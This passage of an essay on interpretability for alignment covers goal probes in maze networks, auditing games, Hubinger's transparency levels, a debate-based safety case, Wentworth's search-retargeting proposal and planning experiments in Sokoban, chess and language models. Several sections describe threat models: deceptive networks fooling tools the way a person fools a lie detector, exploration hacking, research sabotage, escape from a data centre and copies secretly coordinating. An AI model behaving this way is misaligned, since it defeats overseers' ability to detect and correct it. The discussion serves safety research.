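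The detector couldn't find the goal of the network that went to the top-right corner either. When Colognese and Jose probed for the corner's position, all the networks appeared to track it. They weren't sure how the corner-seeking network represented its goal, or whether it did. It might only have learned to prefer moving up or right, in which case there may be no activation that stands for the corner.

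These experiments therefore support part of one claim. They show that probes can find information about a target in a network that seeks it, but not that the network uses the information, although Turner and colleagues had already steered networks of the same kind by changing their activations. The experiments also don't test whether the network has other objectives or could hide the one it has.

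### What a probe score measures

Colognese and Jose originally described a probe's score as a stand-in for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A commenter pointed out that this was wrong, and they added a correction to their post. The reason is a theorem known as the data processing inequality. Let *X* be the position of the cheese and *A* the activations at some layer. The network calculates *A* from the image alone, so

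mutual information(*X*, *A*) ≤ mutual information(*X*, image)

A calculation can lose information about the cheese but can't add any, so the original image contains at least as much of it as any layer does. If a probe's score rises from one layer to a later one, the score must be measuring something other than the amount of information.

Probing measures what the commenter called "usable" information, which depends on how easily a probe can extract the answer. Suppose an image has only two pixels, each black or white at random, and an object is present when they differ. The pixels determine the answer, so they contain one bit of information about the object. But a linear probe only compares a weighted sum of the pixel values with a threshold, so it can classify at most three of the four possible images correctly. If a layer of the network computes whether the pixels differ, a linear probe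 on that layer can classify all four correctly. The mutual information is one bit in both the pixels and the layer, but it is easier to extract from the layer.

The experimental scores are still correct, and the high scores for the cheese are interesting because the trained network put the cheese's position in a form that a simple probe could extract. The low scores for the gem mean less than they first seemed, because the network may have kept the gem's position in a form that a linear probe can't use, and a later layer might still have used it.

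The correction also affects the theory. Colognese and Jose had planned to find objectives by looking for internal states that share a lot of information with the target. Followed literally, this rule would pick out the image of the maze, which shares the most information with the target. They hadn't settled on a replacement when they added the correction.

### Testing a tool on a planted answer

A detector that works on a network its inventors chose may fail on another, and auditing games are a way to test this. The idea for these games comes from how Chris Olah hoped interpretability would be used before deployment, which *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes as a "mulligan", or second try. Developers inspect what an AI has learned, and if it has learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they discard it and train another. This can help as long as the AI isn't actively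 deceiving the tools.

Colognese's version of these games has a Blue Team with a tool, a Red Team that tries to break it, and a judge who makes sure that the Blue Team actually uses the tool. Without the judge, the Blue Team could win in easier ways. If the Red Team trains one network to play good chess and another to play random legal moves, anyone can tell which one is planning by watching a few games. The Red Team could make this harder with a network that looks only one or two moves ahead, or with one that plays to capture the queen instead of the king. Playing to capture either piece leads to many of the same moves, so the tool would have to distinguish closely related objectives.

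Different games test different claims. To test causation, the Red Team names a new object and the Blue Team has to change the network so that the mouse goes there. To test finer reading, the Red Team trains one network to collect objects for as long as it runs and another to stop after a certain time, then asks the Blue Team which is which. Each time the Blue Team passes, the Red Team tries to think of a test the tool will fail, so the Blue Team can't succeed for long by fitting its method to one set of examples.

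The Red Team has to know whether a network has the property, but if it could check this directly, nobody would need the Blue Team's tool. It can reasonably assume that a strong chess network does some kind of search. It can be less sure that a network does none, because even one that plays random moves might search internally for some other reason. Researchers have since played auditing games on language models, which they can train toward a particular goal, but they are still less sure of what the model learned than of what they trained it to do.

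### Hubinger's ordering

Evan Hubinger favours auditing games because they force researchers to ask questions about a whole network, such as whether a dangerous objective exists anywhere in it. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, he calls the ability to answer such questions worst-case transparency. In best-case transparency, researchers pick a component and work out what it does, so they can start with easy components.

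Hubinger arranged the tools he expected alignment to need into eight levels, roughly from easiest to hardest. The numbers in the table are his levels.

| What researchers can understand | In the finished network | In how training produced it | Even when training acts on the tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual components | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A whole network that isn't deceptive | 4 | 5 | 6 |
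| A whole network that is deceptive | 7 | 7 | 8 |

He calls a system "deceptive" if it understands enough about its training to play along with it; being able to tell lies is not enough. Level 7 covers two tasks because he suspects that the only way to understand a finished deceptive network is to understand how training produced it.

The right-hand column covers what happens when developers use a tool to correct a network. Suppose a tool reports that a network cares about gold coins, and developers penalise the network until the report disappears. If the tool stays accurate under this pressure, the network has really stopped caring about coins, but otherwise it may only have learned to care about them in a way the tool can't detect. In 2022 Hubinger thought researchers had made essentially no progress on keeping tools accurate under this pressure, even for individual components.

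Each level requires some of the lower ones, but reaching those doesn't guarantee reaching it. Level 5, for example, combines what researchers would learn at levels 2 and 4. Hubinger warns that real progress will be messier than the diagram, with researchers solving parts of several levels at once. A commenter disagreed with one of the dependencies, expecting that understanding training wouldn't help much in building tools that survive it.

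On this scale, the maze experiments are early work at level 1. Finding every objective in a non-deceptive network is a level 4 problem, and Colognese's proposal needs at least level 7. A team that has only reached level 4 can't rely on its results, because its tool works only on non-deceptive networks and the team can't tell whether its network is deceptive.

Hubinger expects level 7 to be harder than level 6 because a deceptive system could be a more resourceful opponent than a training algorithm. The system could decide to behave well until something very strange happens, then reconsider, even without knowing anything about the researchers' tools. He compares this to a person learning to think in ways that fool a lie detector.

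Hubinger therefore sees level 6 as the turning point. With tools at that level, developers could train away a prerequisite for deception before any deception develops. For example, if an AI has to plan far ahead to deceive anyone, they could keep its planning horizon short. This replaces the claim "we can detect deception" with two smaller ones, that tools can enforce a short horizon and that deception is impossible without a long one. He notes that the plan fails if there is another route to deception. A system with a short horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself and so act as if it had a long one.

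Researchers don't have to work through the levels in order of difficulty. Hubinger thinks they can start at level 4 by playing auditing games, and that what they learn will probably also help with level 1.

### A safety argument with empty boxes

Engineers in several safety-critical industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The UK AI Security Institute has adapted the method for advanced AI. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate, in which two AIs argue about an answer before a human judge.

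One example is an AI that does research inside an AI company. One copy advises the developers but can't run code. Another works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The danger is that the AI sabotages the research, perhaps by faking a result.

Buhl and colleagues divide the claim that the research agent won't cause unacceptable harm into four parts. The first is that training has reached an equilibrium, in which neither debater could do noticeably better with a different strategy. The second is that, in that equilibrium, the AI gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases. The third is that continued training during use keeps this fraction below a slightly higher limit, ε. The fourth is that an AI whose error rate stays within ε can't do unacceptable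 harm in this setting.

Each part can be broken down further. The claim about training needs a proof that a suitable equilibrium exists for debaters with realistic computing power, and signs that further training has stopped helping. It also needs evidence against *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a model might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it.

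Scheming is hard to define, so it is more useful for researchers to ask whether the AI is passing up rewards that it could have earned. One suggested test is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas of this kind, but no robust method yet.

The claim about wrong answers is hard to test because people can't check a superhuman AI's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues get around this with an imaginary procedure, *M*, which follows every possible argument and counterargument to the end and has a simulated human judge assess each one. Nobody could run *M*, so it has much the same role as Shannon's exhaustive chess program. They then split the claim into two parts, that debate gives nearly the same answers as *M* and that *M*'s answers are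 mostly true. A mathematician could try to prove the first part, provided that the debaters can't win with arguments whose flaws are too hard to find. The second depends on the judges, whom researchers could test on mathematical questions with known answers, although judges who do well on those may still be biased on other questions.

The diagrams also include *defeaters*, which are possible facts that would undermine a piece of evidence. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence box blank where they don't know how to support a claim. Two examples are the assumption that small errors in the debaters' probabilities won't change the final answer, and the claim, which they call "mostly a hunch", that exploration hacking is the main way training could miss the right equilibrium. They conclude that current techniques can't support a strong argument of this kind.

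A reader can therefore see exactly where the argument is incomplete, which was much harder with Colognese's original list of capabilities. When it doesn't follow logically that a set of parts is sufficient, the method also requires a separate claim that it is, with its own evidence. For objective detection, the six claims in the first table aren't quite sufficient, because a tool could satisfy all of them and still take a week to find an objective that the AI achieves in an hour.

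Dividing a safety claim into neat parts can also distract from the harm the claim is about. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases for borrowing the name and basic idea from safety engineering while departing from how engineers use them. According to the paper, this work pays too little attention to safety cases as a way of reducing hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly addresses this criticism. It includes continued training during use and lists three ways the research agent could do harm: sabotaged papers, malicious code and escape from the data centre. But it works out the argument only for sabotaged papers.

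### Which test to run first

Once a team has a list of claims, it has to decide which to test first. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay on managing uncertain projects, recommends getting as much information as possible per unit of time. It advises against starting with the easiest part, because that work may be wasted if a harder part turns out to be impossible. Starting with the hardest part isn't always best either, since it may take a very long time.

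In an example with invented numbers, a team wants to know whether its objective detector can support a safety proposal. It could test whether the detector's readings predict behaviour in new mazes, which would take 1 month and have a 0.2 chance of failure. It could test whether changing the detected objective changes the behaviour (4 months, 0.5 chance). Or it could test whether the readings stay correct when training rewards the network for hiding its goal (12 months, 0.6 chance).

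Dividing each chance of failure by the cost in months gives 0.2, 0.125 and 0.05. If the team works through the tests in that order and stops at the first failure, the expected time is

1 + (0.8 × 4) + (0.8 × 0.5 × 12) = 9.0 months

because it reaches the 4-month test only 80 percent of the time and the 12-month test only 40 percent of the time. In the reverse order, the expected time is

12 + (0.4 × 4) + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1) = 13.8 months

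The team would also choose the reverse order if it always tested the most doubtful claim first. Here that rule adds almost five months, though it sounds like good scientific practice.

The rule follows from comparing two neighbouring tests with costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ and failure chances *f*₁ and *f*₂. Running test 1 first saves *f*₁*c*₂ months on average, because a failure makes test 2 unnecessary. Running test 2 first saves *f*₂*c*₁. Test 1 should therefore go first if

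*f*₁ / *c*₁ > *f*₂ / *c*₂

According to the essay, comparing every possible order becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. These premises make that comparison unnecessary, because swapping two neighbouring tests always saves time when the second has the higher ratio, and repeating these swaps puts all the tests in descending order of the ratio.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that any one failure ends the proposal, that the team can run the tests in any order, and that it learns each result only when the test is finished. If a failure could show up at any moment during a test, the essay uses a slightly different measure based on the failure rate. The order in this example stays the same, but in one of the essay's own examples the two methods put a different task first. When the ratios are close, the exact order matters little.

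Independence is a bigger assumption. Suppose the detector would certainly fail the 12-month test if it failed the 4-month test, but would have only a 0.2 chance of failing the 12-month test if it passed the 4-month test. The overall chance of failing the 12-month test is still 0.6, but the chance of passing all three tests rises from 0.16 to 0.32. Because the two tests partly measure the same thing, a team that multiplied the separate chances would underestimate the detector's chance of passing all three.

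A failed test may not rule out the proposal either. According to the essay, a researcher who tries one version of an idea has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible versions. If a linear probe can't find an objective, a different tool still might. Before giving up on the claim itself, the team needs to know why the test failed and whether other tools would have the same problem.

The essay also suggests ways to learn something before a full test. A team could spend a week training one tiny network against its detector before committing a year to the larger experiment. It could also replace an unfinished component with a stand-in that is given the answer. In the maze example, researchers could tell the overseer each network's real goal and see whether the rest of the safety scheme works. The assumed capability then becomes part of an experiment whose results both defenders and critics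 of idealised arguments can use.

### Why parts that pass separately can fail together

Researchers will often test different claims on different networks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the six claims about objective detection is true of 90 percent of networks. If the exceptions are independent, all six claims are true of about 53 percent of networks. If no network is an exception to more than one claim, all six are true of only 40 percent. So even if six papers each confirm one claim on a different network, the whole method could be more likely to fail than to work on a developer's own network.

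Two capabilities can also interfere with each other. A team might show that its detector is accurate on ordinary networks, and separately that its training method removes whatever behaviour it penalises. But if the team then penalises whatever the detector reports, training may favour networks whose bad objectives the detector misses. Both tests were accurate, but neither covered using the tools together. Hubinger therefore treats tools that survive training as separate levels.

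Hubinger points out that researchers could also understand many of the components inside a network and still miss deception, because deception could arise from how the components interact. One component might recognise when a test is over and another might plan how to get around a restriction. Both could have ordinary uses, so an inspector who studied them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

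The debate sketch has a similar weakness. Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions in each run, an average of 10 (1 percent) are bad, and sabotaging a paper takes 50 bad actions. If errors happen independently, the AI will practically never reach 50. But an AI that takes no bad actions in four runs and 50 in the fifth has the same 1 percent error rate. If the limit on errors applies only to the average over many runs, the research could be unsafe even if the error rate and the estimate of what sabotage takes are both correct.

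Buhl and colleagues guard against some of this by resetting the data centre between runs, and they list cooperation across runs as a way their argument could fail. They also require a separate argument that using the research agent and the adviser together adds no new risk, since the two copies might secretly coordinate.

Testing combinations takes many trials. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* describes a project with three steps and ten ways to do each. If researchers can judge each step by itself, they have 30 things to try. If a step works only with the right choices for the other steps, they have 1,000 combinations to try. Separate tests are still useful because a few of them can rule out many combinations. But before relying on a detector, a team would have to test it in an auditing game that combines the conditions in a single network. The network would have a hidden second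 objective and training that rewards concealment, and the detector's reports would determine what happens to it next.

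## Whether trained networks contain the structure that proposals assume

John Wentworth proposed retargeting an AI's search in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), and acknowledged that this depends on the network having a separate goal that developers can replace. He wrote that many alignment proposals describe a complicated scheme, mention that great interpretability tools would make it work better, and then go back to the scheme. He argued that with tools that good, developers could align the AI directly.

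Wentworth makes two assumptions. One is that the AI has an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values, corrigibility or what the user intends. The other is that training produces retargetable search, a process that takes in a goal and returns a plan for achieving it. Developers would then take three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
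3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it pursues that concept.

He thought developers would probably have to combine several of the AI's concepts to express the target. They would also have to repeat the retargeting during training, even while the search was only partly formed, or a misaligned AI might emerge first. He guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values".

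If retargeting the search worked, it would solve inner alignment but not outer alignment, because someone would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He valued it as a baseline that removes one hard part of the problem, while other schemes only shift that difficulty elsewhere. He added that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous, but that is only reassuring if dangerous intelligence requires such a search. His 2025 update to *The Plan* still ends with retargeting the search.

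### Wentworth and Shah on what search is

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah agreed that retargeting was an interesting baseline but preferred the complicated schemes, partly because they don't require retargetable search, which he thought future systems probably wouldn't have. He also argued that these schemes can benefit from tools too weak for retargeting. In a debate between two AIs, for example, a debater that could only show which of its opponent's neurons were active might still warn the judge that the opponent was thinking about making pathogens. Wentworth agreed that these were the main points in dispute.

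Shah gave two reasons for doubting that networks would learn such a search. First, the idea that they would is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and people know little about that. Second, search takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the task is coming up with those plans. If it compares ten plans and all of them are ways to make money, giving it a new goal of being honest would only make it choose the most honest way to make money.

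Wentworth replied that Shah was describing brute force, and that good search algorithms don't work that way. His example was A\*, a standard method for finding routes. It repeatedly extends the most promising partial route, which it chooses by calculating, for each square *n* it could reach,

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

*g* is the number of steps to reach the square, and *h* is a heuristic estimate of how many steps remain. A\* extends the route with the lowest *g* + *h*.

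Shah already knew about A\* and thought it supported his objection, because a heuristic can be specific to one goal. Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with ten squares on each side, and the cheese is at the right-hand end. Every square on the right has a total of 10, but the first square on the left has a total of 12 (1 step taken plus an estimated 11 left), so the search goes right. If the goal moves to the left-hand end but the heuristic stays the same, the search examines all ten squares on the right before it tries the left, so it examines 20 squares instead of 10. When every step offers many choices, a bad heuristic can waste so much time that the search becomes useless.

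Wentworth answered that a program can generate its own heuristics by relaxing a problem's constraints. In a maze, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to estimate how far away the goal is. This works for any start and end point. In the corridor, the program would recalculate its estimates when the goal changed and go straight to the left. Wentworth thought many heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal.

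Shah then described two kinds of AI that Wentworth might have in mind. The first is a single A\* search with a fixed goal. Shah saw no reason for training to keep its heuristics general, since specialised ones would be faster. The second uses A\* as a subroutine, and another part of the AI chooses which problems to give it. Shah thought developers would then mainly need to align that part, and wasn't sure how retargeting the search would help.

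Wentworth meant something closer to the AI with a subroutine. He compared it to a person he knew, whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, handling neighbours' complaints about a party and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He argued that this person must have some process that can take in very different goals and find plans for them. He admitted that people mostly act on stored habits, and that someone whose search had one fixed goal would be single-minded and quite unlike a normal human.

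Shah asked which part developers would replace. He said hardwiring one goal might cripple an AI that keeps giving its search new problems. If it wouldn't cripple the AI, he asked, why hadn't training already hardwired the pursuit of reward? Wentworth answered that the search is recursive. A search for a route from London to Rome might call itself to find a route from London to Paris. Developers would change only the goal of the outermost call, and the search could still set its own subgoals.

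Shah then conceded that a trained network could plausibly have this architecture, and he saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail on it. He hadn't been thinking about recursion, and he agreed that his argument about efficiency didn't clearly apply. But he wasn't sure where the AI's concepts would be in such a network, and he still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search playing only a minor role.

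### The Stockfish objection

Another commenter thought that even a real search might be hard to retarget, and gave the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Stockfish relies on specialised knowledge about winning to search through possible moves quickly. If someone wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible instead, its estimates of who is winning would no longer show which moves to examine, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. (The commenter suggested maximising the largest number of pawns the engine ever has, but this is trivial because players start with eight pawns and can't gain more.) Similarly, an AI could have a concept of human values without being good at predicting which actions would promote them. It might then lose to AIs with skills that fit their goals better.

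One person replied that this applies less to the AIs people worry about most, because a general AI has to be good at unfamiliar tasks. The commenter answered that humans are general too, but are much better at seeking status than at making large cubes of iron. The person who had replied accepted that a retargeted AI might be inefficient, but thought it could still do well enough if developers retargeted all the relevant AIs. The commenter expected even moderate competition to matter, because the efficiency gap could be as large as the one between an older machine learning method and modern training. Someone else pointed out that developers who found the search but couldn't retarget it could still see what goal it had and retrain the model until it learned the right one.

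The objection shows that developers could replace a system's goal and end up with an incompetent system, so an experiment on retargeting should also measure how much skill remains. It does not settle whether networks learn to search.

### What counts as a plan

Experiments can support the claims that a network represents a plan, that the plan causes the network's actions, that the network finds the plan by searching, and that its goal is separate enough to replace. Wentworth's proposal depends on the last claim, which the first three don't establish.

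*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. By these definitions, someone following memorised directions has a plan but isn't searching.

### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

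Before Colognese and Jose probed their maze networks, Alexander Turner and others had changed where a similar network went. Their paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), describes a network with 3.5 million parameters that was trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

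The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. A simple statistical model based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted the choice correctly 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". The network therefore seemed to pursue different goals in different circumstances, in a somewhat predictable way.

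About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each of which forms a 16 × 16 map of the maze. The researchers found 11 channels that tracked the cheese and replaced their activations with activations from other mazes. This replacement changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place.

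The researchers also changed a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure their control, they calculated the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct route to each square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had those probabilities, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move about 1.3 and 2.6 percent of the time, respectively, though it could still arrive after a mistake.

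Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the usual path to the top-right corner.

These results are good evidence that the network represents the cheese's location and uses it to choose actions, but they aren't evidence of search. They also don't show that researchers can replace the network's goal, because the edit could have worked by giving the network false information about where the cheese was. To retarget the network in Wentworth's sense, researchers would have to make it seek something else while it still represented the cheese's location correctly.

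### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays the game very well and solves more levels if it has extra time before moving. It runs its layers several times before each move and keeps some information from one move to the next. Its designers didn't give it a planning algorithm or a model of the game.

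Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such a network had learned to plan anyway. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to both. They mostly used probes with only 160 parameters, which could read the network's activations at just one square. These probes did much better than ones that read the picture of the level directly, so the network, rather than the probes, was probably doing most of the computation behind the predictions.

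Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They improved when the researchers made the network wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation.

Bush and colleagues tested whether these plans caused the network's actions by building levels with a short route and a long one. They tried to steer the network onto the long route by adding the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its vector for a direction of movement to those at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the player solved the level using the long route. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for 200 levels of each kind.

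| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for random vectors had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the trained vectors did better on average in every case. Bush and colleagues also found that, during training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once their probes could read its plans well. Together, these results strongly support the claims that the network represents plans and that these plans cause its actions.

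The evidence for search was less clear at first. Bush and colleagues showed examples where plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and where the network dropped a blocked route for a longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network with 1.29 million parameters and found that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. But they couldn't find any value that the network assigned to competing plans. The benefit of extra thinking time also didn't correlate with how many positions A\* had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search.

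Their edits were also less reliable on hard levels. Attempts to send a box in a particular direction succeeded 49.3 percent of the time on average, and tended to fail when the push would obviously get the box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted success with any of them. If they stopped intervening, the network usually found a better plan and followed it.

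The same group later reached a different conclusion by examining the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of the network's 96 hidden channels stored planned routes. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also tested a random 37 of the route channels, which reduced it by 41.3 percent.

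The weights show how the network builds a plan. Some weights start short pieces of route at the boxes and targets, and others extend these pieces one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another route can take its place. If a box has two possible routes, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers used these findings to strengthen the weights that extend routes by a factor of 1.4. They found the same main parts in four other networks with different random starting weights.

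The researchers presented the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer and noted that its objective differs slightly from its reward. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1 points, but the route channels don't record a route's length. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose a longer one.

Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The network produces competing routes and selects one, but it isn't obvious that it compares their predicted outcomes. It can select a route just because that route connects first. *Searching for Search* (2022) warned that people can name clear examples of search without knowing what the wider category includes. If selecting whichever partial route connects first counts as evaluating the routes, the case for search in this network is strong.

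The evidence that the goal is replaceable is much weaker. The network can already handle new target positions because it reads them from the picture of the level. The edits changed its route but not the rule that boxes belong on targets. The weights that start routes at boxes and targets are part of that rule, so researchers might have to rewrite them to make the network push boxes into corners. They could also add false target signals in the corners, but that would only change where the network detects targets and would leave the rule in place.

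### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search algorithm written by programmers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without that algorithm in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) gives its size as 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. The network takes one position as input and outputs a probability for every legal move, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network.

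Jenner and colleagues used puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking about later moves. They made an altered version of each puzzle, then copied activations from it into the original, one square and layer at a time. They expected this to do more damage on squares that mattered for future moves.

The square where the third move (the player's next move after the opponent replies) would land was unusually important. Changing the activations there did enough damage to lower a 50 percent chance of choosing the right first move to 13 percent. Changing them on most other squares had much less effect. Some attention heads, which are components that move information between squares, carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's square.

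The network therefore represents a likely future move and uses it to choose the current one. The evidence only shows that it looks a few moves ahead along one line of play, on puzzles chosen because they require looking ahead. It doesn't show that the network compares several lines or stores its goal of winning separately.

The network may also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network seems to solve and then forget, and argues that learned preferences override the look-ahead. This would be a serious problem for retargeting, because developers could give the search a new goal and see no change in behaviour if another part of the network makes the final choice.

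### Planning a rhyme

Language models write one word or part of a word at a time. In 2025, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the team found representations of the rhyming word before the model wrote it. Changing these representations changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. For example, if the team replaced a planned "night" with "kite", the rest of the line would have to change to make sense.

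The change in the earlier words matters most because a probe can sometimes predict a future word even when the model isn't planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model only has to keep adding two. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* therefore counts a model as planning only if it works backwards from its goal and prepares a context in which the planned word fits. The couplets meet at least part of this requirement.

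*ParaScopes* (2025) mentions another possible explanation, known as "breadcrumbs". Information that a model computes to predict the next word may also happen to help predict later ones. A probe's success would not distinguish this from planning.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines where models hold planning information for a rhyme and whether it moves as they write. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, it seems to move to the line break before the second line begins. But in steering experiments on open models with up to 30 billion parameters, it stayed at the last word of the first line in most of them, so evidence from one model can't establish that others plan rhymes in the same way. This could also make planning harder to identify. If the first line ends in "light", a representation of that word might help the model find rhymes without containing a choice of which rhyme to use.

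The couplets are evidence that a language model can represent a plan and that the plan affects what it writes. They don't show that the model compared several possible lines. The researchers could replace the planned word, but reaching that word is only a subgoal of writing a poem. In Wentworth's terms, they changed one of the inner calls, and it isn't known whether there was an outermost call.

Researchers have also looked for longer plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in small grid worlds. The model's behaviour varied with the difficulty of the task and changed little when the researchers altered details irrelevant to the goal. But objects that only looked like goals could influence it.

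Probes found information about the positions of the agent and the goal in the model's activations. The activations also contained information about longer plans before the model wrote out its reasoning, but mostly reflected the next action afterwards. This supports the claim that the model represents goals and plans, but probes alone can't show that these representations cause its actions. The result also raises a problem for Wentworth's second step, because if a model works out part of its plan in writing, the search may not be located entirely in its activations.

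### Whether goals depend on the observer

These experiments assume that researchers can say what a system's goal is. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that a system's goal isn't an objective fact. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well someone's model fits the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise a measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, which treats a system as having a goal to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it is pursuing that goal. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does just as well as one that is desperate for cheese. If the maze contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, someone could describe the mouse as trying to reach the black hole. The measure has a rule that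 excludes goals a system can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard think whether this works may depend on how researchers describe the situation.

A further problem is how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food. A goal with conditions *p*₁, …, *pₙ* can be made more specific by adding another condition, *pₙ*₊₁. Tests in which the extra condition is always true can't distinguish the two goals. For example, if every maze in an experiment takes less than a minute to solve, "reach the cheese" and "reach the cheese within a minute" predict the same behaviour.

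More agents make this harder. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead a competitor. To tell which, an observer has to consider what each mouse believes about the other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

Researchers who look inside a network still have to choose what to look for. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss an experiment that trained a classifier to recognise goal-directed networks from their activations. Its designers had assumed that networks trained with sparse feedback are more goal-directed than those trained with frequent feedback, so the classifier could only learn that distinction.

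This argument is a problem for any detector meant to identify a network's one true goal. The maze network, for instance, could have two competing goals or a single complicated goal that depends on distances. The argument is less of a problem for experiments that change behaviour, because whether a Sokoban-playing network takes the long route after an edit doesn't depend on how anyone describes its goal. But the problem returns when developers choose a replacement goal, because two versions of the goal could lead to the same behaviour in every test and different behaviour later. Choosing between them is part of outer alignment.

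### What would settle it for frontier models

The language model experiments described here used Claude 3.5 Haiku and fairly small open models, which are much less capable than today's strongest systems. To settle whether a frontier model has a replaceable goal, researchers would have to replace a goal in that model.

One team could train a frontier model to pursue a known goal across many kinds of work, as in some auditing games. Another team would find where the model stores that goal, say in advance which part they intended to change, and replace the goal with one they hadn't used while developing their method. The edited model would have to pursue the new goal on unfamiliar tasks and work out suitable subgoals for itself. It should also stop pursuing the old goal, even when pursuing it would be easy.

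The researchers would need to check that they hadn't simply given the model a false belief. If it used to favour one company's products, it should now stop favouring them but still know which company made them. They would also have to rule out a change that an ordinary instruction could produce. A user can already ask a language model to pursue many goals, but the model may still have an underlying goal of its own. The edit should therefore last when the user changes the task or gives no instructions about the goal.

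To answer the Stockfish objection, they could compare the edited model with one that developers had trained for the new goal from the start:

skill retained = (edited − original) / (trained − original)

Each term is a model's score on the new goal. If the original model scores 10, the edited model 55 and the specially trained model 70, the edit achieves 45/60, or 75 percent, of the improvement that training produced. A percentage near 100 on many different goals would be strong evidence for retargetable search.

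A failed edit wouldn't show that the model lacks retargetable search, because the researchers might have changed the wrong part. They would have stronger evidence against it if they could explain how the model pursues its goal and show that the goal is spread across specialised habits throughout the network. Replacing the goal would then mean retraining most of what the model can do.

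## Whether the assumed tools can be built

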